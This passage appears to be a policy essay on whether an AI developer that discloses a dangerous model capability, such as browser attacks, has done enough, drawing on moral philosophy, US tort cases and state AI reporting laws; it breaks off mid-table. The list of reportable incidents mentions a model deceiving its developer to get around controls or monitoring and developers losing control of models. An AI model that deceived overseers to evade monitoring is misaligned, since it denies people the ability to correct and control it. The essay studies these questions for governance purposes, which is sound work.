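A developer can also warn the people in danger, who might then protect themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed a warning of this kind in his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice* and returned to the example in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*.

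Town officials must remove hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses. If they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply, but digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of people who are especially sensitive to them. The officials choose a remote new site, fence off both sites and put up large signs. They wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and work when few people are outside. They also use newspapers, mailings, radio, television and trucks with loudspeakers to tell everyone to stay indoors.

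Some people get hurt anyway. One man never hears about the danger and goes out for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but is curious to see the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Most people feel that she has less to complain about than he does, and Scanlon considers two explanations for this.

According to the *Forfeiture View*, the woman gave up her right to complain when she knowingly passed up the chance to stay safe, whether or not her choice was foolish. Scanlon imagines another woman who weighs the danger carefully and decides that, at her age, finishing an outdoor project matters more to her than avoiding the risk. She seems just as responsible for what happens to her as the woman who climbed the fence.

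Scanlon thinks the Forfeiture View puts too much weight on the moment of choice. He describes a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, so he didn't knowingly give anything up. Yet if the officials did enough to warn and protect him, he still has no valid complaint.

On Scanlon's own view, the *Value of Choice* theory, a warning matters because it gives people a good chance to avoid the harm, which they have reason to want. The curious woman and the forgetful man had that chance, but the man who never heard the warning did not. The officials may still have done enough for him, but only because reaching the last few people would have been far too burdensome.

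If ignoring a warning were enough to forfeit any complaint, officials who drove uncovered trucks through the town would owe nothing to anyone who heard the warning and went outside. Scanlon treats the warning as one precaution among several, so those people could still complain that the officials should have covered the trucks.

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Alex Voorhoeve raises a problem for both views. He supposes that the officials must choose between two campaigns. A standard warning would reach everyone, but it would make one woman curious enough to visit the site and ruin her lungs. A more vivid warning would scare even her into staying home, but each leaflet would cost more, so one man would never receive one and would go for his walk. The officials can predict all this, but they don't know who the two people are.

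Voorhoeve expects most people to choose the standard warning, because the woman could avoid the harm and the man couldn't. But on Scanlon's theory, people have reason to want a warning about toxic waste only because it makes injury less likely, and this warning made the woman's injury more likely. Scanlon answers that such warnings are valuable to people in general. Voorhoeve replies that if officials can predict how people will react, they can't ignore the prediction. He also rejects forfeiture, because it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own unwise choices. He thinks officials should ask which outcomes people could reach and how well placed they are, given their dispositions, to reach the good ones.

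AI companies can learn how people respond to their warnings. If the last five warnings led nobody to update their software, a company can't assume the sixth will make everyone safe.

### If nobody can get indoors

Now suppose the residents live in an open field with no buildings. The officials use the same signs and loudspeakers, and everybody understands the warning. Then the trucks go by and people breathe in the chemicals.

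The warning doesn't relieve the officials of responsibility here on either view. The residents had nowhere to go, so they never passed up a chance to stay safe and forfeited nothing. For the same reason, the warning didn't give them a valuable choice. The officials would have to put up shelters, move the residents or postpone the work.

Most real cases fall in between. A resident may be able to get indoors only by losing a week's wages, or may be too frail to walk to the nearest house. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, in which Scanlon restates his theory, mentions a rock climber who signs a waiver acknowledging the risks. The waiver carries some weight because the climber can easily stay at home.

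In the browser example, the browser's makers can repair the flaw and its users can install the repair. A patient whose hospital runs the browser can do neither, and may not be able to choose another hospital. So the same disclosure can give some people a real chance to avoid harm while leaving others aware of a risk they can't avoid.

Surprising capabilities are also harder to warn about than chemicals. The town officials know what is in the ground and which roads the trucks will take. A company that has just discovered one unexpected skill may not know which others the model has, so it can't tell people what to avoid. It can warn that the model attacks browsers, but the model might also be able to attack a water plant.

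Scanlon's officials also had a good reason for creating the danger, because leaving the waste in place would have poisoned the water. Voorhoeve notes that even defenders of forfeiture would presumably require an adequate reason for attaching the harm to the person's choice. A developer that keeps a dangerous model running needs a comparably strong reason. Warning residents wouldn't make it acceptable for a town to move the waste at noon because the drivers dislike getting up early, and a developer that only wants its engineers to finish their work sooner is more like that town than like Scanlon's officials.

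### Telling people is not asking them

People can fully understand a danger without agreeing to it, and medicine treats the two as separate matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a medical intervention requires informed consent to be legitimate. A surgeon who describes the risks of an operation and then operates without waiting for an answer has informed the patient but does not have consent.

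In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only person able to repair it, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Adding up the risks favours sending the repairman, with 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. But Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

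If the manager tells the repairman the odds and the repairman volunteers, sending him is much easier to defend. If the manager tells him the odds but orders him in anyway, the information makes very little moral difference. An AI developer that publishes a warning and keeps developing is doing something closer to giving the order, although the risk to each person is far smaller.

The developer could object that it can't ask everyone. Hansson begins with the principle that people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, though other considerations can override it. If only actual consent could override it, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in their town, and the drivers could forbid the resident to heat a house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this.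 The first is to count risks as rights violations only above some threshold. The second is to let people sometimes infringe the right, provided they compensate those they expose to risk.

Hansson prefers to look at how a society distributes its risks. He rejects allowing every risk whose total benefits outweigh it, because one person could then suffer for everybody else's gain. But he finds it too strict to require that each risk benefit the person who bears it, since that would rule out nearly all traffic. He therefore considers exchanges of risk, in which you might live near a factory whose products you never buy while somebody far away lives near the factory that makes yours. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

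Disclosure alone doesn't meet this standard. A clinic in a country where the company doesn't sell its model gets none of the benefits, but an attacker could still use the model against it. Sending the clinic an honest report wouldn't make this arrangement fair. The report might help the clinic discover that it was getting a bad deal and demand free repairs or a say in the decision, which is a good reason to send it, but the arrangement would stay unfair until someone met those demands.

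### Reporting somebody else's danger and reporting your own

A cyclist who notices an open manhole and phones the council has probably done all she has to, since she didn't create the hazard and may have no safe way to cover it. A workman who took the cover off and is sitting beside it has to put it back, even if he makes the same call.

Whistleblowers are usually more like the cyclist, though they work for the people who removed the cover. The business ethicist Richard De George set out conditions for when an employee may go public about a company's conduct, and *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) lists four of them. The company must threaten serious harm to its employees or the public. The employee must first tell an immediate supervisor and, if that achieves nothing, go through the company's other channels, up to the board if possible. The employee must also have documented evidence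 that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. In De George's wider theory, the employee should also have good reason to expect that going public will bring the necessary change.

Novakovic applies the conditions to Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Its financial planners were knowingly giving elderly and vulnerable customers harmful advice. Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to put things right before he went to the media in 2013. He couldn't end the practice himself, and everyone who could had failed to, so disclosure was his only remaining option.

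A company reporting on its own model can't make the same argument. De George's internal steps are meant to reach someone who can stop the harm, and the company's board already has that power. A board that approves both a disclosure and continued use of the model has skipped the step that would have made the disclosure less necessary. An individual engineer at the company, however, may be in Morris's position. If her manager and the board have ignored her warnings, telling a regulator may be all that anyone can ask of her.

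Michael Davis's theory of whistleblowing seems at first to be more favorable to the company. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, Davis holds that the whistleblower's obligation comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) tests the theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle exploded, when he could no longer save the crew. A theory based on preventing harm therefore has difficulty explaining why he had to speak. Davis's explanation is that staying silent would have made him complicit.

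If telling the truth ends complicity even when it prevents no harm, a developer can end its part in hiding a danger by publishing a report that nobody acts on. But it is still helping to create the danger, because its model is still running. Boisjoly's position was different, since he had opposed the launch and wasn't the one carrying it out. Complicity is also the wrong term for the developer's role in running the model. If running it is permissible, there is no wrongdoing to be complicit in, and otherwise the developer is itself the wrongdoer.

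A developer is closer to the cyclist when it warns about its rivals' models, since it can't switch those off.

### The case for letting governments decide

The best argument that disclosure is enough is that the company lacks the authority to decide whether a dangerous model should be used. That decision involves weighing the hacking of hospitals against faster software repairs, and perhaps against the military plans of other countries, and nobody elected the company's executives to make it. If they stop on their own judgement, they impose their view of the risks on everybody who would have benefited. So they should tell a legitimate government everything they know and follow its decision.

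Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, distinguishes several things people mean when they call someone responsible. Some of these claims justify blame, some limit what we owe to a person, as the signs in the waste example do, and others concern who has the authority to make a decision. The argument from democratic authority is about this last kind of responsibility, not blame. According to the argument, disclosure gives the decision to those with the authority to make it. The company remains answerable for telling the truth and for obeying the decision.

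I find this persuasive about who should have the final word. But governments take time to decide, and the company must choose what to do with the model in the meantime. If it lacks the authority to decide what risks society should run, it can hardly claim the authority to keep imposing them while it waits. It doesn't need anyone's permission to leave an unreleased model switched off. A pharmacist who suspects that a batch of pills is contaminated should report it to the regulator, but it wouldn't be undemocratic for her to keep the pills off the shelf until the regulator replied.

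The pharmacist's choice is harder if her customers already depend on the pills. Similarly, if thousands of hospitals use a released model to defend their networks, withdrawing it overnight could also hurt people. The company would then have more reason to consult a government first. The argument from authority is therefore a stronger objection to abruptly withdrawing a released model than to delaying a release, suspending internal deployment or postponing a larger successor.

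It also matters which country's government decides. A government can speak for its own citizens, but attackers could use the model against people in other countries, who had no vote and perhaps no warning. The government must also have the legal power to stop the company, because otherwise the company still makes the decision in practice, even if it has formally handed it to an agency.

### What a government's silence means

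Suppose the company tells the government everything and hears nothing back. Can it take this as permission?

Silence sometimes counts as agreement. If a woman writes to her flatmates that she will hold a party on Saturday unless somebody objects by Thursday, and they all read the message and say nothing, she can reasonably go ahead, because they knew she was asking, had a deadline, and could easily have objected. If one of them had been in hospital without a phone, she could not have taken his silence as agreement.

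A government may stay silent for many reasons. The report may be sitting unread in someone's inbox, two agencies may be arguing over who should handle it, or technical staff may still be running tests. Officials may also think the plan is a terrible idea but have no legal power to stop it. Their silence amounts to permission only if they have authority over the plan, have considered it, and have decided to allow it.

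The government's silence might still be evidence that the plan is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on the government's power to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its plan is too dangerous. A weak agency would object to 30 percent of dangerous plans and, by mistake, to 5 percent of safe ones. Its silence would lower the chance that the plan is too dangerous only to about 42 percent. If the agency would instead object to 95 percent of dangerous plans, and still to 5 percent of safe ones, its silence would lower the chance to 5 percent. Yet a company is more likely to hear nothing from the weak agency, because it objects to fewer plans.

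Explicit government permission to use a model is better than silence, but it doesn't remove all of the company's responsibility. The company can still choose not to use the model, just as a driver can go slower than the speed limit in fog. If the company later learns something new, it can't rely on a decision that officials made without that information. A government order to keep the model running, perhaps for national defence, would leave the company with less control and therefore arguably less responsibility for what followed.

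A company that really wants the government to decide can make an answer more likely by asking a direct question, addressing it to an official with the authority to say no, and proposing a date for the reply. It can also keep the model switched off until the reply comes, which would give the official the time she needs but would be a pause.

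## When the law accepts a warning as enough

American courts have spent decades deciding whether a company that warned about a danger must still pay when somebody gets hurt. Most of these cases fall under *tort law*, the largely judge-made rules that let people sue those who wrongly injured them. The usual claim is *negligence*, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, didn't take that care, and so caused the injury. A warning is often part of reasonable care, and occasionally it is all that a court requires.

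According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers so far. No court has ruled on whether a developer that discloses a dangerous capability and continues development is liable for the harm that follows. The best guide is how courts have decided cases about drugs, tires, asbestos and cigarettes.

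### Warning somebody who can prevent the harm

A company that sells a prescription drug can usually warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. Courts call the doctor a *learned intermediary*. *Current Applications & Limitations on the Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes Reyes v. Wyeth (1974), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that the doctor makes "an individualized medical judgment" based on knowledge of both the drug and the patient. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar view in Centocor v. Hamilton (2012). Bexis (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, quotes the court as leaving the final decision about treatment to the doctor and the patient.

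The company in Reyes lost anyway. A nurse at a county clinic had given a baby girl an oral polio vaccine, and the girl caught polio. No doctor had weighed the risk for her, so the reason for the rule didn't apply, and the company couldn't rely on the rule.

Courts apply similar reasoning outside medicine. Under the *sophisticated-user* rule, a manufacturer needn't warn trained people about dangers already known in their trade. In Johnson v. American Standard (2008), an air-conditioning technician sued because nobody had warned him that heated refrigerant can give off a toxic gas. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because technicians with his training could be expected to know this.

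The *bulk-supplier* rule covers companies that sell raw materials to manufacturers. A firm that sells raw asbestos can't label every pipe made from it, so it may be able to rely on the manufacturer to warn the people who handle the pipes. The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) concerned a man with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, who sued a supplier of raw asbestos. Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), a law firm's bulletin, sets out the court's two conditions. The supplier must warn the buyer or sell to one that knows or should know of the danger, and it must reasonably rely on that buyer to pass the warning on.

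The supplier had sold to Johns-Manville, a company with long experience of asbestos. HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* reports that the supplier still lost because it hadn't shown that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

In all these rules, somebody who understands the danger can prevent the injury. An AI developer could arrange something similar by letting only established security firms use its model, telling them what attacks it can write, and leaving them to judge whether each job is safe. Those firms would be in roughly the doctor's position. A government agency that takes a phone call about the model would not, because nobody there decides beforehand whether an engineer should use it. The developer also can't assume that the agency will warn the hospitals.

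Even where these rules apply, they protect the company only against the claim that it failed to warn. If a batch of pills is contaminated, the patient can still sue, no matter how thoroughly the manufacturer briefed the doctor.

### When the company could have made the thing safer

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and severely injured him. A label on the tire warned people never to do this. But according to testimony described in Quimbee's summary of the case, the tire's bead, which grips the rim, was prone to breaking, and other manufacturers had already switched to a safer one that would have prevented the injury. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the company argued in effect that Martinez should have read the label, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment against it.

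The same rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of a product generally has to do so and can't substitute a warning, because warnings don't reach everybody and people who read them may be careless. The previous Restatement, by contrast, let a seller assume that people would follow an adequate warning.

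For a developer, a safer design might mean training the model to refuse requests for attacks or adding a filter that blocks them. If such a measure would have worked at a reasonable cost, warning the public wouldn't excuse leaving it out. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, likewise lists design defects and failures to warn as separate grounds for suing a developer, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

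It is unclear whether existing product law covers AI models. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge let design and warning claims proceed in 2025. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq says it is still an open question whether the chatbot is one. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

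Product law also applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so it wouldn't cover a thief who stole the weights or an engineer who misused an unreleased model. If no safer version of a product exists, courts rarely call it defective unless it has very little social value, which isn't true of a good programming assistant.

### When reasonable care means stopping

A negligence claim can cover a company's decision to keep selling a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a woman had died of a lung disease after taking Redux, a weight-loss drug that federal regulators had approved. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a range of duties, from giving a warning to strengthening it to taking the drug off the market. *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), decided by the same court a few weeks later, restated the holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should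 know, is too dangerous for any patient.

Few AI models would fail that test, because a model that attacks browsers can also help people repair them. But negligence can also apply to things that aren't too dangerous for everyone. In the British case Bolton v. Stone (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the road. The club won because balls so rarely went that far. Lord Reid added that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

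Scholars disagree about whether this reasoning would help with surprising capabilities. In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law covers missing precautions, not the choice to take up a dangerous activity. If current science can't predict or prevent a model's behavior, no court can name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite the remaining risk can itself be careless, and cites Lance and Lord Reid in support. He expects a jury to have little sympathy for a developer who argued that the danger was impossible to control.

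Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing than Weil's once a developer has made a disclosure. A company that has announced that its model can attack browsers can no longer call such an attack unforeseeable, and a court can name an obvious precaution, which is to stop using the model until the safeguards work. Weil's objection is stronger for capabilities that nobody has found yet.

### Paying for harm despite every precaution

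For a few activities, courts impose *strict liability*, which means that the defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. In the classic case, Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he hadn't personally been careless. American courts now apply the idea to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Courts reason that anyone who chooses to impose an unusual danger on the neighbours should bear its cost, so a blasting company must pay for a house it damages even if it put up signs and sounded a siren.

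No court has classed AI development as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles, which are that courts usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and that the current Restatement excludes activities in common usage, which building powerful models may become. Legislatures could remove both obstacles. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable and bar liability waivers, so a developer couldn't protect itself by having customers sign a statement that they understood the danger.

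Under strict liability, a developer that warns of a danger must still pay for any damage its model causes, but it can keep running the model. The worst disasters would cause more damage than it could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason, because a jury might find that the safer choice was careful enough to avoid liability.

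### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Sometimes the danger is a person whom the defendant can only partly control. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapists he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he should be confined, and they told the campus police so orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar later killed her.

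In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Whether a warning is enough depends on the circumstances. The therapists had already warned somebody with legal power over Poddar, but the victim's parents could still sue. California has since made the duty more definite. Lior (2026) explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that therapists there can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 that only permit therapists to act.

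Lior would extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies that learn a user is dangerous. OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025 but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including the shooter. In Gavalas v. Google, a father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks, and that no one restricted it before his son killed himself. Lior considers whether such a duty exists an open question for the courts.

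Unlike a dangerous user, a dangerous capability usually has no identifiable victim to warn, as Tatiana Tarasoff was, because the next victim could be any hospital with an unpatched browser. That makes a duty harder to establish, since many courts require an identifiable victim. But a developer also has far more control over its model than a therapist has over an outpatient. Letting therapists discharge their duty with two phone calls makes sense partly because they can do little else, whereas a developer can switch the model off.

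### How cigarette labels became a defence

In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, then adopted a rule that every pack and every advertisement must disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Before the rule took effect, Congress passed a weaker law that required packs, from 1966, to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". It also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements.

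In 1969 Congress changed the wording of the cigarette warning label from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials from radio and television. It also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. Tobacco companies had been fighting lawsuits since the 1950s, but they apparently first used these clauses as a defence in Rose Cipollone's case. Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year.

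The jury found that one company, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn before 1966. It also found that Cipollone had knowingly accepted the danger and was 80 percent responsible, so her estate received nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken express promises about its cigarettes. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on several issues.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how far cigarette warning labels protected the industry. It held that the 1965 law barred no lawsuits for damages. The justices split three ways on the 1969 law, and the middle position, which had four votes, decided the outcome.

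| Claim against the company | Barred by the 1969 law? |
|---|---|
| Its later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Yes |
| Its advertising played down the danger and so undid the label's effect | Yes |
| It was negligent in its testing or research | No |
| It broke an express promise about safety | No |
| It lied deliberately, or hid facts it had to disclose outside its advertising | No |
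| It conspired with other companies to deceive the public | No |

The companies also conceded that the law generally left them with a duty to use a demonstrably safer design. In Altria v. Good (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court again let smokers bring a fraud claim, this time over cigarettes sold as "light".

The label therefore helped the companies in two ways that wouldn't help a developer much. The bar on lawsuits came from the clause that Congress had written. The Supreme Court noted that a mandatory warning doesn't by itself rule out further duties under state law, and there is even less reason for a voluntary warning to do so. A developer would need a similar clause in a federal AI law. The label also made it easier to blame smokers, who could have declined to buy the next pack. It would be harder to blame a hospital patient, who never chose to be near the model.

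### Suing a developer that gave a warning

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example breaks into the hospital's computers, and a patient who is injured as a result sues the company. The company had told a government agency about the model two weeks before.

The patient must first show that the company had a duty to guard against somebody else's crime. Courts sometimes decline to recognise such a duty, but they are more willing to do so when the defendant kept something very dangerous. Ramakrishnan cites United States v. Stevens (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a possessor of anthrax had to guard against a third party stealing it and using it to kill. Negligence also covers internal deployment, which product law does not.

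The company would then offer the warning as proof of diligence, while the patient's lawyer would use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have long admitted a company's own safety reports as evidence that it knew of a risk or could have foreseen it, and argues that having such reports creates a duty to act on them. If the company did nothing, a jury might find that it consciously disregarded a known danger and add *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant, to the victim's compensation.

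The company's published promises could also be used against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the accepted standard for frontier developers already includes a plan to halt unacceptably risky work, so a company without one may be breaching its duty of care. No court has adopted that view. But according to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a developer that wrote a halting rule and then ignored it would have trouble defending its conduct.

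The warning would help the company more if the hospital sued. If the company had sent the hospital a fix for the browser and the hospital had not installed it for a month, a jury might assign the hospital some of the fault. If the hospital lost $10 million and was 30 percent at fault, it would typically recover $7 million. It might recover nothing if its losses were purely financial, since negligence law covers those only in narrow circumstances. Neither the hospital's share of the fault nor the limit on financial losses would defeat the injured patient's claim.

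A developer's lawyers might therefore conclude that not testing, or not publishing, is safer. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most troubling effects of relying on lawsuits, since society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Legislatures could make a company pay extra if it harmed somebody and hadn't taken reasonable steps to find and disclose the incident. He doubts this would be enough, because even a well-designed lawsuit starts after the injury. He concludes that governments or independent experts need legal power to check developers' precautions beforehand.

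## Telling governments: what they learn and what they can stop

A government that hears about a dangerous capability early enough could prevent injuries by ordering the developer to stop or by helping hospitals defend themselves. But a report can fail at any of the several steps required before it leads to an order.

### From a test result to an order

Suppose the company in the browser example works in a country with an AI agency, and an engineer discovers the browser attack three weeks before release. The company must first decide whether the law requires a report. If the law covers only accidents, no report is required, because nobody has been hurt. If it covers dangerous capabilities, the company may answer that it is still checking the result. OpenAI took 25 days to do this kind of checking with Astra.

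The report must also be specific enough for officials to use, which a phrase like "significant advancements" is not. Officials need to know which software the model can attack, how often it succeeds, how much human help it needs, who can use it today and when the company plans to release it.

The reporting deadline also affects whether the agency can decide before the release. Suppose the company discovers the capability 21 days before the release, and the agency needs ten days to test the model and five to decide. If the company reports the discovery that day, the agency finishes six days before the release. If the law allows 15 days to report and the company uses them all, the agency finishes nine days after the release. Delaying the release by nine days would close that gap, so a very short pause can determine whether a report is useful.

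The office that receives the report has to pass it to people who can protect the browser's users and otherwise keep it secret, because criminals could use it. Its testers need access to the model and must be about as good at elicitation as the company's own engineers. If they are worse, they may fail to reproduce the attack and conclude that the company exaggerated.

Finally, somebody must have the legal authority to stop the company, and the company must have a reason to obey. A fine won't stop a release that earns far more than the fine. An order to stop internal use is even harder to enforce, because outsiders can see whether a product is on sale but not whether a few hundred engineers are still using it.

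### Two designs for a reporting system

Researchers had worked on several of these problems before any American state passed a law about them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearing house for reports about "dual-use" capabilities, meaning powerful skills that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. Anyone who found such a skill, usually the developer, would tell a central government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the important ones to defenders, such as the agencies responsible for computer security or disease control. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore any attacker, hears about the capability.

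The design is loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. One maker can usually fix a flaw in a browser, but a model that can attack browsers might also attack hospital software, water plants and banks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the president or Congress to set up working groups of defender agencies, each with a designated lead. Without them, no one is clearly responsible for newer risks such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

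In one of their two worked examples, which closely resembles the browser case, a developer finds before release that its model is skilled at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use that skill to strengthen critical infrastructure. They also note that companies that rent out computing power could help enforce the rules, presumably by cutting off customers that break them.

The experts interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, because they fear punishment for leaving something out, and the coordinator may be swamped. Companies may also report too little if they worry that the law won't protect them when a report falls outside its scope. Surprising capabilities make this worse, since a definition can't list capabilities that nobody has thought of yet.

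*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report and to whom. Developers would give details of current and future training runs only to governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. This shared information would include accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, so it would cover the browser attack even though nobody had been hurt. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

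Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: security good enough to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They acknowledge that building this combination would take governments time and talent. They also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields. That would help with expertise, but if the agency that understands a report isn't the one that can act on it, the warning has to be passed on again and could be lost.

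### What lawmakers adopted

When both papers appeared, an executive order from President Biden already required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states were the first to act to replace it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents".

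New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar. Governor Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers don't have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

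Lawmakers in both states adopted the parts of the researchers' proposals that cover how reports are submitted and shared. Each law names an office to receive reports, sets deadlines, exempts the reports from public-records requests and allows officials to forward them to other agencies. Neither law sets up working groups to act on the reports or requires developers to share information with one another in return for receiving it.

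The most important omission for surprising capabilities is in the definition of an incident. Both laws list four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

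Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed, and it concerns misbehaviour, not skill. The browser attack fits none of them, and even the later break-in at the hospital probably wouldn't qualify. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If the risk comes from a cyberattack, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight, but here an engineer was giving the instructions.

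The state could still learn about the browser attack in two other ways. If the company assessed whether internal use of the model posed a catastrophic risk, it would have to send California a summary, but normally only once every three months. It would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it released the model, so the state might see that summary no earlier than customers.

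An employee may be free to report a danger months before her employer has to. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish staff responsible for assessing these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about its activities, if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

### Four regimes compared

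The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses a model's size to determine when a developer's duties begin. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, or of learning that it will. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can meet their further duties. It includes a safety report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the market. The company must update and submit that report if something later seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe, such as a change in the model's capabilities. A surprising capability in a released model could therefore trigger a report before it had hurt anyone. Meta declined to sign the Code but is still subject to the Act.

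The US federal government has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The order behind it asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Because the tests concern hacking, the framework is the closest federal match to what happened in the browser example. It also partly meets O'Brien and colleagues' call for more government involvement in testing.

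Little else about the framework is public. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models are probably less capable than the best closed ones, but their developers can't recall them once they are released.

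| | What triggers a report | Unreleased models covered? | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who can order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
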